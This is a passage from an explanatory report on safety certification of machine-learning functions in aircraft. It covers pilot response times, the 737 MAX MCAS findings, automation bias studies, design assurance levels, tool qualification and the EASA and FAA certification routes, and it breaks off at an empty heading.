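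Many of these pilots had good reasons. US crews may disregard an alert if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear, or if complying would endanger the flight. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of alerts came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. The recordings therefore don't show how often pilots made mistakes. They also can't be used to test the 5-second figure, because the radars took a reading only about every 4.6 seconds, too seldom to measure reaction times.

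A safety case that assumes every pilot responds can understate the risk of collision. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the current version of TCAS cut the risk of a near collision to 1.59% of its original level when both crews responded, but only to 9.61%, six times as high, when one did not. Londner and Moss ran nearly four million simulated encounters and found that using an average response rate also understated the risk, because pilots tended to be less likely to comply in the encounters most likely to end in a collision.

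A further problem for machine learning is that the 5 seconds give the pilot time to obey the instruction but not to check it. To catch a wrong instruction, the pilot would need independent information about where the other aircraft is, and time to compare it with the instruction. In clear air the pilot might look out of the window, but in cloud they have only the traffic display, which relies on the same tracking data, and perhaps information from air traffic control. The FAA, with good reason, expects crews to follow a resolution advisory immediately. A crew can therefore help avoid the other aircraft and still be unable to catch the model's errors.

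An analyst with a week to review a finding has time to investigate it. For the unusually fast approaches described earlier, replaying the flights might take two hours, checking the speed sensors half a day and reaching the crews two days. If the work takes twice as long as planned, the airline can wait before changing its procedure, but crews will keep flying the approach as they do now, which matters if the finding is real and urgent. The analyst can also ask a colleague to repeat the work without seeing the model's answer, which no pilot can do in 5 seconds. Extra time does not help with a flight the model never flagged, and an analyst with too many false alarms may not use the time well.

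### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known aircraft whose safety assessment relied on a response pilots did not give. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The original version used one such sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

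In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's design assumptions. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim away the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

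Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading. Pilots in the tests therefore felt the controls grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not face the other alerts that the false reading set off in the accidents, including a stall warning that shook the control column. The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. It recommended that manufacturers consider how the combined effect of all alerts changes the way pilots recognise and respond to a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for validating such assumptions.

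Pilots also had little time to respond. The US House transportation committee noted in its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

A correct diagnosis and a quick decision were not always enough. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer then tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. An analysis that ended with the crew switching off the trim would have omitted the last item in step 1, whether the crew can carry out the tasks that remain.

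A developer of a machine-learning function can easily repeat the mistake by feeding a wrong number into the autopilot, which tests only the response to that number. Feeding a misleading image into the whole system also shows which other displays go wrong, which alarms sound and whether the pilot still has any reliable information.

### Experiments on monitoring and taking over

People who work with a reliable aid check it less. Psychologists call the resulting errors automation bias. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it.

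In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and everyone had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed the aid about 65% of the time.

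Experience does not remove the effect. In a related simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting indications that had never appeared.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did a simple flight tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 80% when its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they detected nearly all the failures. This is a problem for designers, because good automation is consistently reliable and pilots always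 have other tasks.

Taking over also takes longer than noticing the need to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control of a self-driving car on a motorway when there was no emergency. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. The time allowed for a takeover has to cover the slowest drivers, so a designer can't rely on the average.

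None of these numbers should be used directly in an aircraft's safety case, because students differ from pilots, driving on a motorway differs from operating on a runway, and drivers with no emergency may take their time. But the effect is consistently in the same direction, and it appears in professionals too. An analysis that assumes a monitoring pilot will notice every silent error needs separate evidence for that assumption.

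### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed flying long-haul airliners with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually with a single pilot throughout. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpit designs, flying the cruise with one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. Flying with a single pilot throughout raises the same problems for more of the flight.

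Most of the hazards identified are everyday ones. The pilot at the controls may fall ill or become drowsy, and has to leave the seat to use the toilet. Nobody cross-checks what that pilot enters or reads. The resting pilot could in principle take over, but must first wake, reach the flight deck and find out what is happening, and people think slowly just after waking. This takes minutes, which may be fast enough for a slow fuel leak but is far too slow for a sudden loss of control.

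The study found that evidence for the safety of one-pilot cruise is missing, which rules out certification for now. It did not show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous, or that better automation could never make it safe. A level 2B virtual co-pilot would have to do what the second pilot does today, including noticing when the first pilot has stopped responding.

### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

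A common proposal is to explain to pilots why a model reached its output, which might help them catch its mistakes. According to EASA, the value of an explanation depends on who receives it and how much time they have.

With seconds left, a pilot needs to know what to do and whether the system is working within its limits. On a TCAS display, for example, a green band on the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to fly, and a red band marks those to avoid. The display does not explain how the system weighed a climb against a descent. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may bring no benefit in a time-critical situation, and that a long one loses its value if the person cannot absorb it. For a vision system, the most useful message may be that the camera image is outside the conditions the model was built for, provided the message comes with an action the pilot has practised.

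Some explanation can come before the system acts. EASA counts training as a form of explanation, since pilots who have learned how a system behaves can interpret its actions in flight. It also wants the crew to be told before any automatic action that changes how the aircraft flies. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know before the drag increases. When a diversion is still an hour away, the crew has time for more detail, such as which weather report the system used and how it weighed fuel against distance.

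Investigators and analysts need much more detail. EASA calls for recordings that let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and the exchanges between the system and its user. An engineer might replay the images from a bad landing and remove one feature at a time, as Fremont's team did with shadows. An analyst could ask which measurements made the model flag a flight, then check the sensors that produced them. These methods can take hours, so a pilot could not use their results during a landing.

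Explanations can also make people worse at catching a model's errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on text-based tasks, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. A developer should therefore test an explanation on cases where the model is wrong and measure whether people reject more of those outputs with the explanation than without it, rather than only asking pilots whether they like it.

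### Whether a person in the loop is a real safeguard

The case for keeping people involved is that they have information the model lacks. A pilot who ignores a collision alert on a parallel approach may be looking at the other aircraft. A crew can hear a colleague's radio call, smell smoke or remember that a runway has new markings. People can also respond to situations missing from the training data, and the Lion Air crew that landed safely was dealing with a system its manuals had not described. These advantages are greatest outside the model's ODD, where its performance is weakest.

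Critics reply that the person often becomes a nominal safeguard, included to complete the safety argument and take the blame. They argue that designers automate the easy work and leave the human to handle rare emergencies with little practice and no warning. The monitoring experiments and MCAS support this view. EASA now warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

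Better interfaces can prevent some operator errors. An older version of TCAS used the spoken instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", which always meant reducing the rate of climb or descent. According to the FAA, some crews increased it instead and lost separation from other aircraft. The current version replaces the phrase with "Level Off, Level Off". The fix is simple, but it took real incidents to reveal that pilots misread the original instruction.

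Training helps with errors that instructors can foresee and rehearse. It can help crews take over faster and teach them which conditions make a camera unreliable. It seems less likely to prevent inattention, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were already trained professionals. Training also cannot give crews information that the cockpit does not provide.

If the time budget still cannot be met, the remaining option is automatic protection. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, studied aircraft that follow TCAS instructions automatically. It found that automatic responses with a delay of 4 seconds or less significantly improved safety, whatever share of pilots it assumed would comply. By the earlier calculation, responding one second sooner gains only 25 feet, so in practice much of the benefit probably comes from aircraft that would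 otherwise not have responded.

Automatic response helps when pilots are slow or absent, but it doesn't protect against wrong instructions. If a neural network chose the manoeuvre, the autopilot would fly a mistaken descent as promptly as a correct one, and the crew would have even less time to intervene. The function would also move from level 1B to level 2A, and the pilot would supervise the manoeuvre instead of flying it. Unless tests show that pilots can catch a wrong instruction in time, a developer who automates the response can't count the pilot as a safeguard against one and has to find an independent automatic check instead.

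## Setting the level of assurance

Analysts can set the level of assurance once they know which errors a person or another system will catch. The level depends on how people use the model, so the same engine-fault network might need little formal evidence on the ground but the most rigorous kind in flight.

### Five steps from function to level

EASA's 2024 concept paper puts the hazard assessment first, then the safety objectives, a preliminary architecture and finally the assurance level. This order makes it harder for a developer to choose an affordable level and then describe the hazard to fit it. The steps below follow the same logic and add a branch for offline tools.

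1. State the intended function. Write down the task, the operating conditions and the decision or action that the output may influence. EASA suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for. "Detects engine faults" is too vague to classify, because it leaves out who acts on the detection.
2. Find the worst credible failure condition. The FAA's circular on system design has analysts look for failure conditions at the level of the aircraft, the system and the equipment. They should assume the worst phase of flight and consider both missed faults and false alarms.
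3. Ask how soon harm follows. A short time doesn't make the harm more severe in itself, but it rules out slow checks.
4. Ask whether an independent check stands in between. Like a human safeguard, it has to catch this particular error in time. It also has to use information that did not come from the model.
5. Assign the level. If the output affects the aircraft or its crew in flight, the function gets a DAL. If people use the output on the ground, decide whether the tool needs qualification, meaning evidence that they can rely on it where nobody independently checks its output.

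The choice of DAL greatly affects the work required, because it sets the number of DO-178C objectives and the structural coverage that tests must achieve. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists both for each level.

| Level | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
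| B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | None |

The largest drop in the number of objectives, 36, is between levels C and D. According to Dmitriev and colleagues' analysis, the objectives that a trained network cannot meet also no longer apply at level D. A developer of a machine-learning function therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D, which gives reviewers good reason to examine that argument closely.

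### Allocating levels to functions and items

Engineers assign levels to functions and then to items. A function is what the system does, such as keeping the aircraft on the centreline. An item is a piece of software or hardware that performs part of a function. The function's level depends on the severity of its failure conditions and, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes, on any protection the system's architecture provides.

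An item that can cause a catastrophic condition by itself needs level A. An item can have a lower level only if something else must also go wrong for the condition to occur. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation at an FAA software and hardware conference, defines a functional failure set as a single member, or a specific group of members, whose abnormal behaviour leads to the failure condition.

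Suppose a neural network uses camera images to steer the aircraft after landing, and a separate monitor takes over if the aircraft drifts too far. The aircraft leaves the runway only if both go wrong. For a catastrophic failure condition that requires two independent parts to go wrong, SAE's guidelines allow assurance level A for one and at least C for the other, or level B for both. Each part must also meet the level for any harm it can cause alone.

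*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a typical version of the first option, with level A for a simple monitor and level C for the complex function. This puts the most demanding work on the part that is easiest to verify. The arrangement also depends on steering remaining available. If the monitor can only disconnect the network, and nothing else can steer at 70 m/s, disconnecting it is also dangerous, so the analyst has to classify the loss of steering as well as wrong steering.

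The members must be independent in what they do and in how engineers developed them. Otherwise, one mistaken requirement or design error could make both fail. Copies of one network are not independent because they share its mistakes, and networks from different teams may not be either if the teams trained them on the same images. An analyst therefore has to search for common causes of failure before lowering either member's assurance level.

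An item may also need a probability target. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the example of a notional system in which a network helps to estimate an aircraft's attitude. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, so the function gets level A and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per approach. The developer must then follow a process suitable for level A and calculate the network's probability of failure across its operating conditions.

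This second task is new because safety engineers do not normally give software a failure rate. EASA, however, wants developers of machine-learning systems to choose performance measures that yield an observed probability for each relevant failure mode. As with other software, tests alone could not demonstrate a rate as low as the target in the example. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* also urges caution about such calculations, and objects that the method behind an earlier claim to have determined failure rates for an aviation system was not fully explained in public.

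### Why a small model gets no reduction

Neither EASA nor the FAA has accepted the argument that a network should get a lower assurance level than the rest of a large, conventionally built system because it is only one small file.

EASA groups a model with the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output, and calls the group an AI/ML constituent. Developers allocate an assurance level to the constituent, and no item inside may have a lower one. In a level C constituent for runway alignment, for example, the code that crops the image, the network and the code that converts its output to metres would all be level C. Separate constituents can have different levels if the safety analysis supports it. On a plain reading, an independent monitor outside the constituent can still justify a lower level for the whole constituent.

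The FAA took a similar position on the cruise-level tool from Collins Aerospace. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA kept the network at level D even though it was a software sub-component. Lowering it by even one level would have put it at level E, where DO-178C has no objectives. This is the applicant's account of a single project, and the FAA has not made this position a general rule.

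Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the caution to limited experience in operation and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. A simpler reason is that the rigour of development should match the severity of the failure conditions that the item contributes to, as Airbus said in a comment recorded in EASA's *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017). Even a network that fits in a few kilobytes can contribute to a severe failure, for example by turning an aircraft towards another one.

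The restriction can create extra work for developers. Suppose the output software in a constituent rejects any engine temperature that is physically impossible. That check may catch real errors, but it cannot lower the network's level, because both are inside the same constituent. To lower the level, the developer would have to build the check as a separate item and show that it is independent. The extra work does force the developer to state exactly what the check protects against. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows.

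### When an offline tool needs qualification

DO-178C specifies when a software development tool needs qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. According to Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, the basic test is whether a developer uses the tool to meet an objective without verifying its output. If so, the tool gets a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The level depends on the DAL of the airborne software and on which of three criteria the tool meets.

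| What the tool could do | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output is part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping or reducing another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that converts a trained network into flight code meets criterion 1. A program that checks whether code follows the project's coding rules meets criterion 3, provided the developer uses its result for nothing else. If the developer also uses a tool's result to skip a different check, criterion 2 applies. According to Pothon (2013) in *DO-330/ED-215*, this is because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and the developer is removing one.

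At level A or B, moving from criterion 3 to criterion 2 raises the requirement from TQL-5 to TQL-4. The developer must then describe everything the tool does, not only the features the developer uses, and verify that the tool meets that description. Pothon notes that without this evidence, the developer can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 but has to keep the other check.

Qualifying one tool can also require qualifying others. *FTP1009 Rev 6*, an information paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry group, states that any unverified tool used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 needs qualification too. The paper does not have the force of guidance. If the tool is itself a trained model, this requirement would seem to cover the training software, which is often a large open-source package not written for aviation.

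This table covers tools for making airborne software, so an airline can't look up its maintenance model in it. DO-330 is meant for other fields as well, but Pothon explains that each field must first define its own criteria and decide which TQL follows from them. Maintenance has no settled equivalent for machine learning. In 2024, EASA listed maintenance among the fields without guidance on initial safety assessment and planned to develop a risk assessment process specific to AI.

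Under the general principle in EASA's 2026 conference paper, a tool that an approved organisation uses may not need qualification if people verify its output "fully and independently". If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

"Fully" is a demanding condition. Even when mechanics inspect every engine that a model flags, they don't verify its decisions to leave other engines unflagged.

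### One engine-fault model in three uses

As an example, a network might read vibration, exhaust temperature and oil pressure from each engine of a twin-engined airliner and estimate the probability of a bearing fault. The numbers and classifications here are illustrative. Real ones would depend on the aircraft and need the regulator's agreement.

In the first use, an airline's model ranks 80 engines every evening, and its mechanics have time to inspect four. The model ranks a faulty engine 30th, nobody inspects it, and it fails in flight two weeks later. The aircraft can land on its other engine, so an analyst might class the missed fault as major. The analyst should also ask whether the model could miss the same fault in both engines of one aircraft, which could be catastrophic.

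The airline still carries out its scheduled inspections, and the engines still have their ordinary warnings. As long as the ranking only adds inspections, a wrong ranking leaves both protections intact, so the tool probably needs no qualification. If the airline starts to cancel scheduled inspections for low-ranked engines, it is relying on 76 unchecked results a night and should qualify the tool.

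In the second use, the same model tells pilots which engine is faulty and advises them to shut it down. In the worst case, one engine is failing and the message names the other. In 1989, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 made this mistake without any such model. They shut down the healthy engine, the damaged one failed on the approach to land, and 47 people died near Kegworth in England.

The error matters even though real faults are rare. If a fault triggers the message once in 100,000 flight hours, and the message names the wrong engine one time in 100, a wrong message will occur about once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷). That is 100 times the guideline rate for a catastrophic condition.

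The pilots may have several minutes in the cruise to compare the message with the engine instruments. If realistic tests show that they reliably catch a wrong message, the remaining effect might be extra workload and a smaller safety margin. That effect would be classified as major, and the function would be level C. The evidence would have to be strong, because pilots readily acted on a false fire message in Mosier and colleagues' simulator study. Without that evidence, the function would be level A.

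In the third use, the system reduces thrust automatically to protect a damaged engine. False alarms might reduce thrust on both engines just after take-off. Both engines run the same frozen model in the same weather, so the two errors could easily coincide. The crew would have only seconds to work out what had happened and restore power, which is too little time to count on a recovery. The function is level A, which EASA doesn't yet accept for machine learning.

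A simple limiter, built conventionally to level A, could block any automatic reduction near the ground and allow a reduction on only one engine at a time. The model might then need only level C, if the limiter doesn't depend on the same engine sensors. The limiter would sometimes block a reduction that the engine needed, so the analyst would have to show that the crew could handle a damaged engine at low height, as crews do today.

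| Use | Worst plausible outcome | Time before harm | Independent check | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking engines overnight | Missed fault and an engine failure in flight (major) | Days or weeks | Scheduled inspections and ordinary engine warnings | No qualification while both remain; qualification if the ranking replaces inspections |
| Advising the pilot | Crew shuts down the healthy engine while the other is failing (catastrophic) | Minutes in the cruise, less after take-off | Crew compares the message with engine instruments | Level C if tests support the check; otherwise A |
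| Reducing thrust automatically | Both engines lose thrust after take-off (catastrophic) | Seconds | None, unless designers add a limiter | Level A for the function; perhaps C for the model with a level A limiter |

### Common mistakes in classification

An offline result can become part of an aircraft. Suppose engineers use the engine model to determine normal vibration levels, then load a table of warning limits based on them into every aircraft's engine monitor. The model runs only on the ground, but if a limit is too high, the whole fleet loses that warning. DO-178C calls such a table a parameter data item. In *AC 20-115D*, the FAA expects developers to have an approved process for this data and to protect software loaded in the field against corruption or partial loading. Those protections can show that the aircraft received the intended file, but not that the numbers in it are right.

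The model now produces part of the airborne software, so it would probably meet criterion 1. If the engine monitor is level C, the model would then need qualification at TQL-3. The alternative is to verify the table itself. An engineer can check 12 vibration limits against test data in an afternoon, which is likely to be far easier than qualifying a neural network. Checking a table with millions of entries would require another tool, which may itself need qualification.

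Another mistake is to classify a function as advice when crews always follow it. If pilots act on 95 of every 100 wrong messages, their check stops only 5% of the errors, and the analyst should classify the function almost as if it were automatic. Sometimes the operating procedure requires crews to comply at once, as with collision alerts. In other cases, the habit develops over time. Adelard warns that people may keep trusting a system because it worked well at first or on easy cases, even after changes in its data or surroundings have made it less reliable. A classification that was right when the system entered service can therefore become wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

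A check may also use the same data as the model. If a vibration sensor slowly loses sensitivity, the network and a conventional alarm that uses the same sensor will both miss the fault. A second network trained on the same maintenance records may have the same gaps. Adelard says that monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data face many of the same assurance problems as the model. It also advises against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. Metal particles in the oil, or a mechanic's inspection with a camera inside the engine, would give the airline separate evidence of a bearing fault.

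### How a report for Britain's nuclear regulator classifies AI

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard's report, which is a consultant's proposal and not ONR policy. Adelard sorts AI systems by autonomy into four groups:

- Information: the system gives operators data or insight but no suggested action.
- Advice: it suggests actions, and an operator must actively accept them.
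- Limited control: it takes simple actions within set limits, such as moving a single actuator.
- Full autonomy: it plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems.

Adelard counts predictive maintenance as advice, so the overnight ranking and the cockpit message would fall into the same group, although the ranking allows weeks for a check and the message only minutes. Automatic thrust reduction would count as limited control. As with EASA's levels of authority, the category indicates little about severity or the time available for a check, so an analyst would still need the hazard assessment.

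Whether a failure is tolerable is a better guide to how much evidence is needed. According to Adelard, designers can sometimes make a failure tolerable by limiting the output, for example with a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. In the engine example, they might cap the automatic thrust reduction at 5%. If the aircraft could safely lose 5% of thrust from both engines at any point in the flight, the model's failures would be tolerable because no output could cause a catastrophe.

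British nuclear operators would have to show that an AI component is preferable to a conventional one, as well as safe, because they must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard points out that a random number generator with a capped output could also be safe. Aviation's DAL system starts from the severity of failure and has no equivalent step, so a developer who meets the objectives for level C does not have to show that a neural network was the best way to build the function.

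## Choosing the certification route

A DAL sets how much evidence a developer has to produce, and the certification route determines who judges it and against which document. As of December 2026, no regulator has finished general rules for machine learning in aircraft, so an applicant still has to agree many of the terms with EASA or the FAA project by project.

| Route | What it covers | Latest status |
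|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition | One project, using objectives from EASA's concept papers | In use since 2022 |
| EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General European standards for systems at levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still outstanding in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Links from those standards to each field of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
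| FAA issue paper | One project, using evidence agreed with the FAA | In use |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A joint industry standard that both regulators could recognise | Draft in October 2026, with a publication target of 31 December |

Only special conditions and issue papers can support an approval now. The other documents are drafts or plans, but they give developers a good idea of what regulators are likely to want.

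### Special conditions in Europe

EASA can add a special condition to a project when a design has a novel feature that the existing specifications don't adequately cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is EASA's special condition for neural networks. EASA wrote it after receiving proposals to embed trained networks in aircraft systems, and it supplements the specifications for small aeroplanes.

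The three-page special condition mainly requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper, published in December 2021, and to plan the development accordingly. A concept paper has no legal force by itself, but once the special condition applies to a project, a developer who ignores an applicable objective, such as one on data quality, has failed to show compliance.

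EASA found the existing specifications inadequate on explainability and on the ethics-based assessment, which covers questions such as whether pilots might lose skills by relying on the system. The usual standards for systems, software and hardware still apply alongside the new objectives.

The 2022 condition refers to a concept paper that covers only level 1. The 2024 paper adds level 2. EASA reports that it already applies both papers to certification projects through special conditions. According to CAPA, EASA's Guillaume Soudain said the agency was also updating the special conditions for large aeroplanes.

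EASA's draft third concept paper adds level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA describes it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap. A developer who plans a project around the draft may have to redo some work if the final objectives differ.

### EASA's proposed rules

Special conditions must be applied project by project, and EASA wants to replace them with general standards. Its first notice of proposed amendment toward that goal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and allows for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a report in the trade publication Aviation International News.

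These standards are deliberately generic. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect them to the existing regulations for each field of aviation. Until it does, a developer can't tell exactly how the standards will apply to, say, a change to an airliner's cockpit.

EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or published the second. An applicant starting now should therefore expect to begin under a special condition and ask EASA what will happen if the rules change during the project.

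### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's civil aviation regulation, 2018/1139. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. Existing aviation authorities and approval procedures stay in place, so a developer still deals with EASA.

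Article 108 originally covered only some fields of aviation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and describes the change as a technical correction.

| Field | Articles of 2018/1139 | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | 17 and 19 | AI Act, Article 108 |
| Air traffic management and navigation services | 43 and 47 | AI Act, Article 108 |
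| Unmanned aircraft | 57 and 58 | AI Act, Article 108 |
| Aircrew | 27 | 2026 regulation |
| Air operations | 31 and 32 | 2026 regulation |
| Aerodromes | 36 and 39 | 2026 regulation |
| Air traffic controllers | 50 and 53 | 2026 regulation |

The Commission must take the requirements "into account", which leaves it some discretion. For example, the requirement for human oversight may need a different form in a system that acts within seconds. The 2026 regulation also sets no deadline for the aviation rules, whereas it requires the equivalent machinery rules to apply by 2 August 2028.

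The duty covers only safety components, which the 2026 regulation redefines. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera system that warns of nearby aircraft clearly qualifies because its purpose is to reduce the risk of collision. A tool that recommends an efficient cruise altitude might not, but the developer would need the hazard assessment to show that a bad recommendation is harmless.

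### Issue papers in the United States

The FAA has no separate rule for machine learning. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA asks applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant work through it in an issue paper, which records the problem, each side's position and the solution they agree on.

EASA's special condition adds requirements on explainability and ethics, whereas an FAA means-of-compliance issue paper only establishes what evidence will show that a neural network meets existing requirements. An applicant with FAA agreement may therefore still need to do more work for EASA, even if both regulators accept the same test results.

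According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA prefers in its roadmap to start with narrow, low-criticality uses, such as advisory functions at level D, and suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The agency held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 before publishing the roadmap, and has continued them since.

Issue papers bind only the projects they cover, and the FAA does not normally publish them. Another company may know that an agreement exists without knowing how much test data the FAA required. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses, so applicants can see what to expect.

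### The draft joint standard

Both the FAA and EASA recognise DO-178C for airborne software. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on a counterpart for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft applies to machine-learning constituents, a grouping EASA also uses. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, distinguishes a constituent that contains several pieces of software and hardware from one that is part of a single piece. In both cases, the developer draws a boundary around the constituent and applies the new process inside it.

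Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The new standard puts two Vs side by side to make a W. The first produces a trained model, and the second turns it into working avionics. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main processes, illustrated here with a camera system that detects other aircraft:

1. **Assess the system.** Engineers identify the failure conditions and assign a level, as for any system. If the constituent needs level A or B, they cannot use the standard.
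2. **Write requirements for the constituent.** They might require it to detect a light aircraft 2 km away in 95% of daylight encounters. They also define its logical architecture, such as a step that crops the image, a network that finds the aircraft and a step that calculates its bearing.
3. **Manage the data.** The team sets quality criteria, collects and labels images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
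4. **Design and train the model.** Engineers choose the type of network, train it and tune it.
5. **Verify the results.** They check the data, the descriptions of the processing and the trained model against the requirements. This completes the first V.
6. **Implement the constituent.** Programmers and hardware engineers build the flight version under DO-178C and DO-254, which remain unchanged.
7. **Integrate and compare.** Engineers check that the installed model still performs like the trained one. They have to do this in the complete software or system, because tests of separate pieces cannot show it.
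8. **Verify the system.** The team returns to the aircraft-level process and tests whether the whole function meets its requirements.

Validation, in the aviation sense, checks whether the requirements are the right ones, and it also runs through the first V. If the detector meets its 2 km requirement but needs to detect fast aircraft at 4 km, verification succeeds but validation fails. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the data they tune a model on, so plans should specify which meaning applies.

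The W-shaped process includes the trained model in the chain of evidence. The first V shows that the model meets its requirements, and the second shows that the flight software reproduces the model. Nobody has to explain each weight, but the argument then depends heavily on the data in step 3 and the tests in step 5.

The first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. It leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is covering in separate reports. Developers therefore can't rely on it for their whole certification case.

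Publication of the standard has been delayed. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information, the worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning was June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, early users may have to interpret it for six months without the examples.

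Publication alone wouldn't make the standard an accepted means of compliance, since each regulator has to recognise it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard may not be ready in time for the European rules. EASA also wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, include the whole development of a model, and reflect experience from several real projects.

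### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA will initially accept only machine-learning constituents that contain no items at level A or B, the two highest levels, and the joint standard has the same limit. The committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for those levels. The presentation lists more learning techniques as a planned addition in the second issue, but not higher levels.

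The limit applies to the machine learning constituent, so a level A function can still contain machine learning if its architecture allows a lower level for the model. SAE gives two options for a catastrophic condition, but the neural network can't be level B, so only the pairing of levels A and C is available. Without a conventional, independent level A part, the design currently has no certification route in Europe.

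A fixed limit is easy to apply and protects passengers while regulators learn. But it treats very different models alike, limiting both a small network that imitates a known table and a camera network to level C. It also adds to developers' incentive to understate a hazard.

### The FAA's objection to the draft

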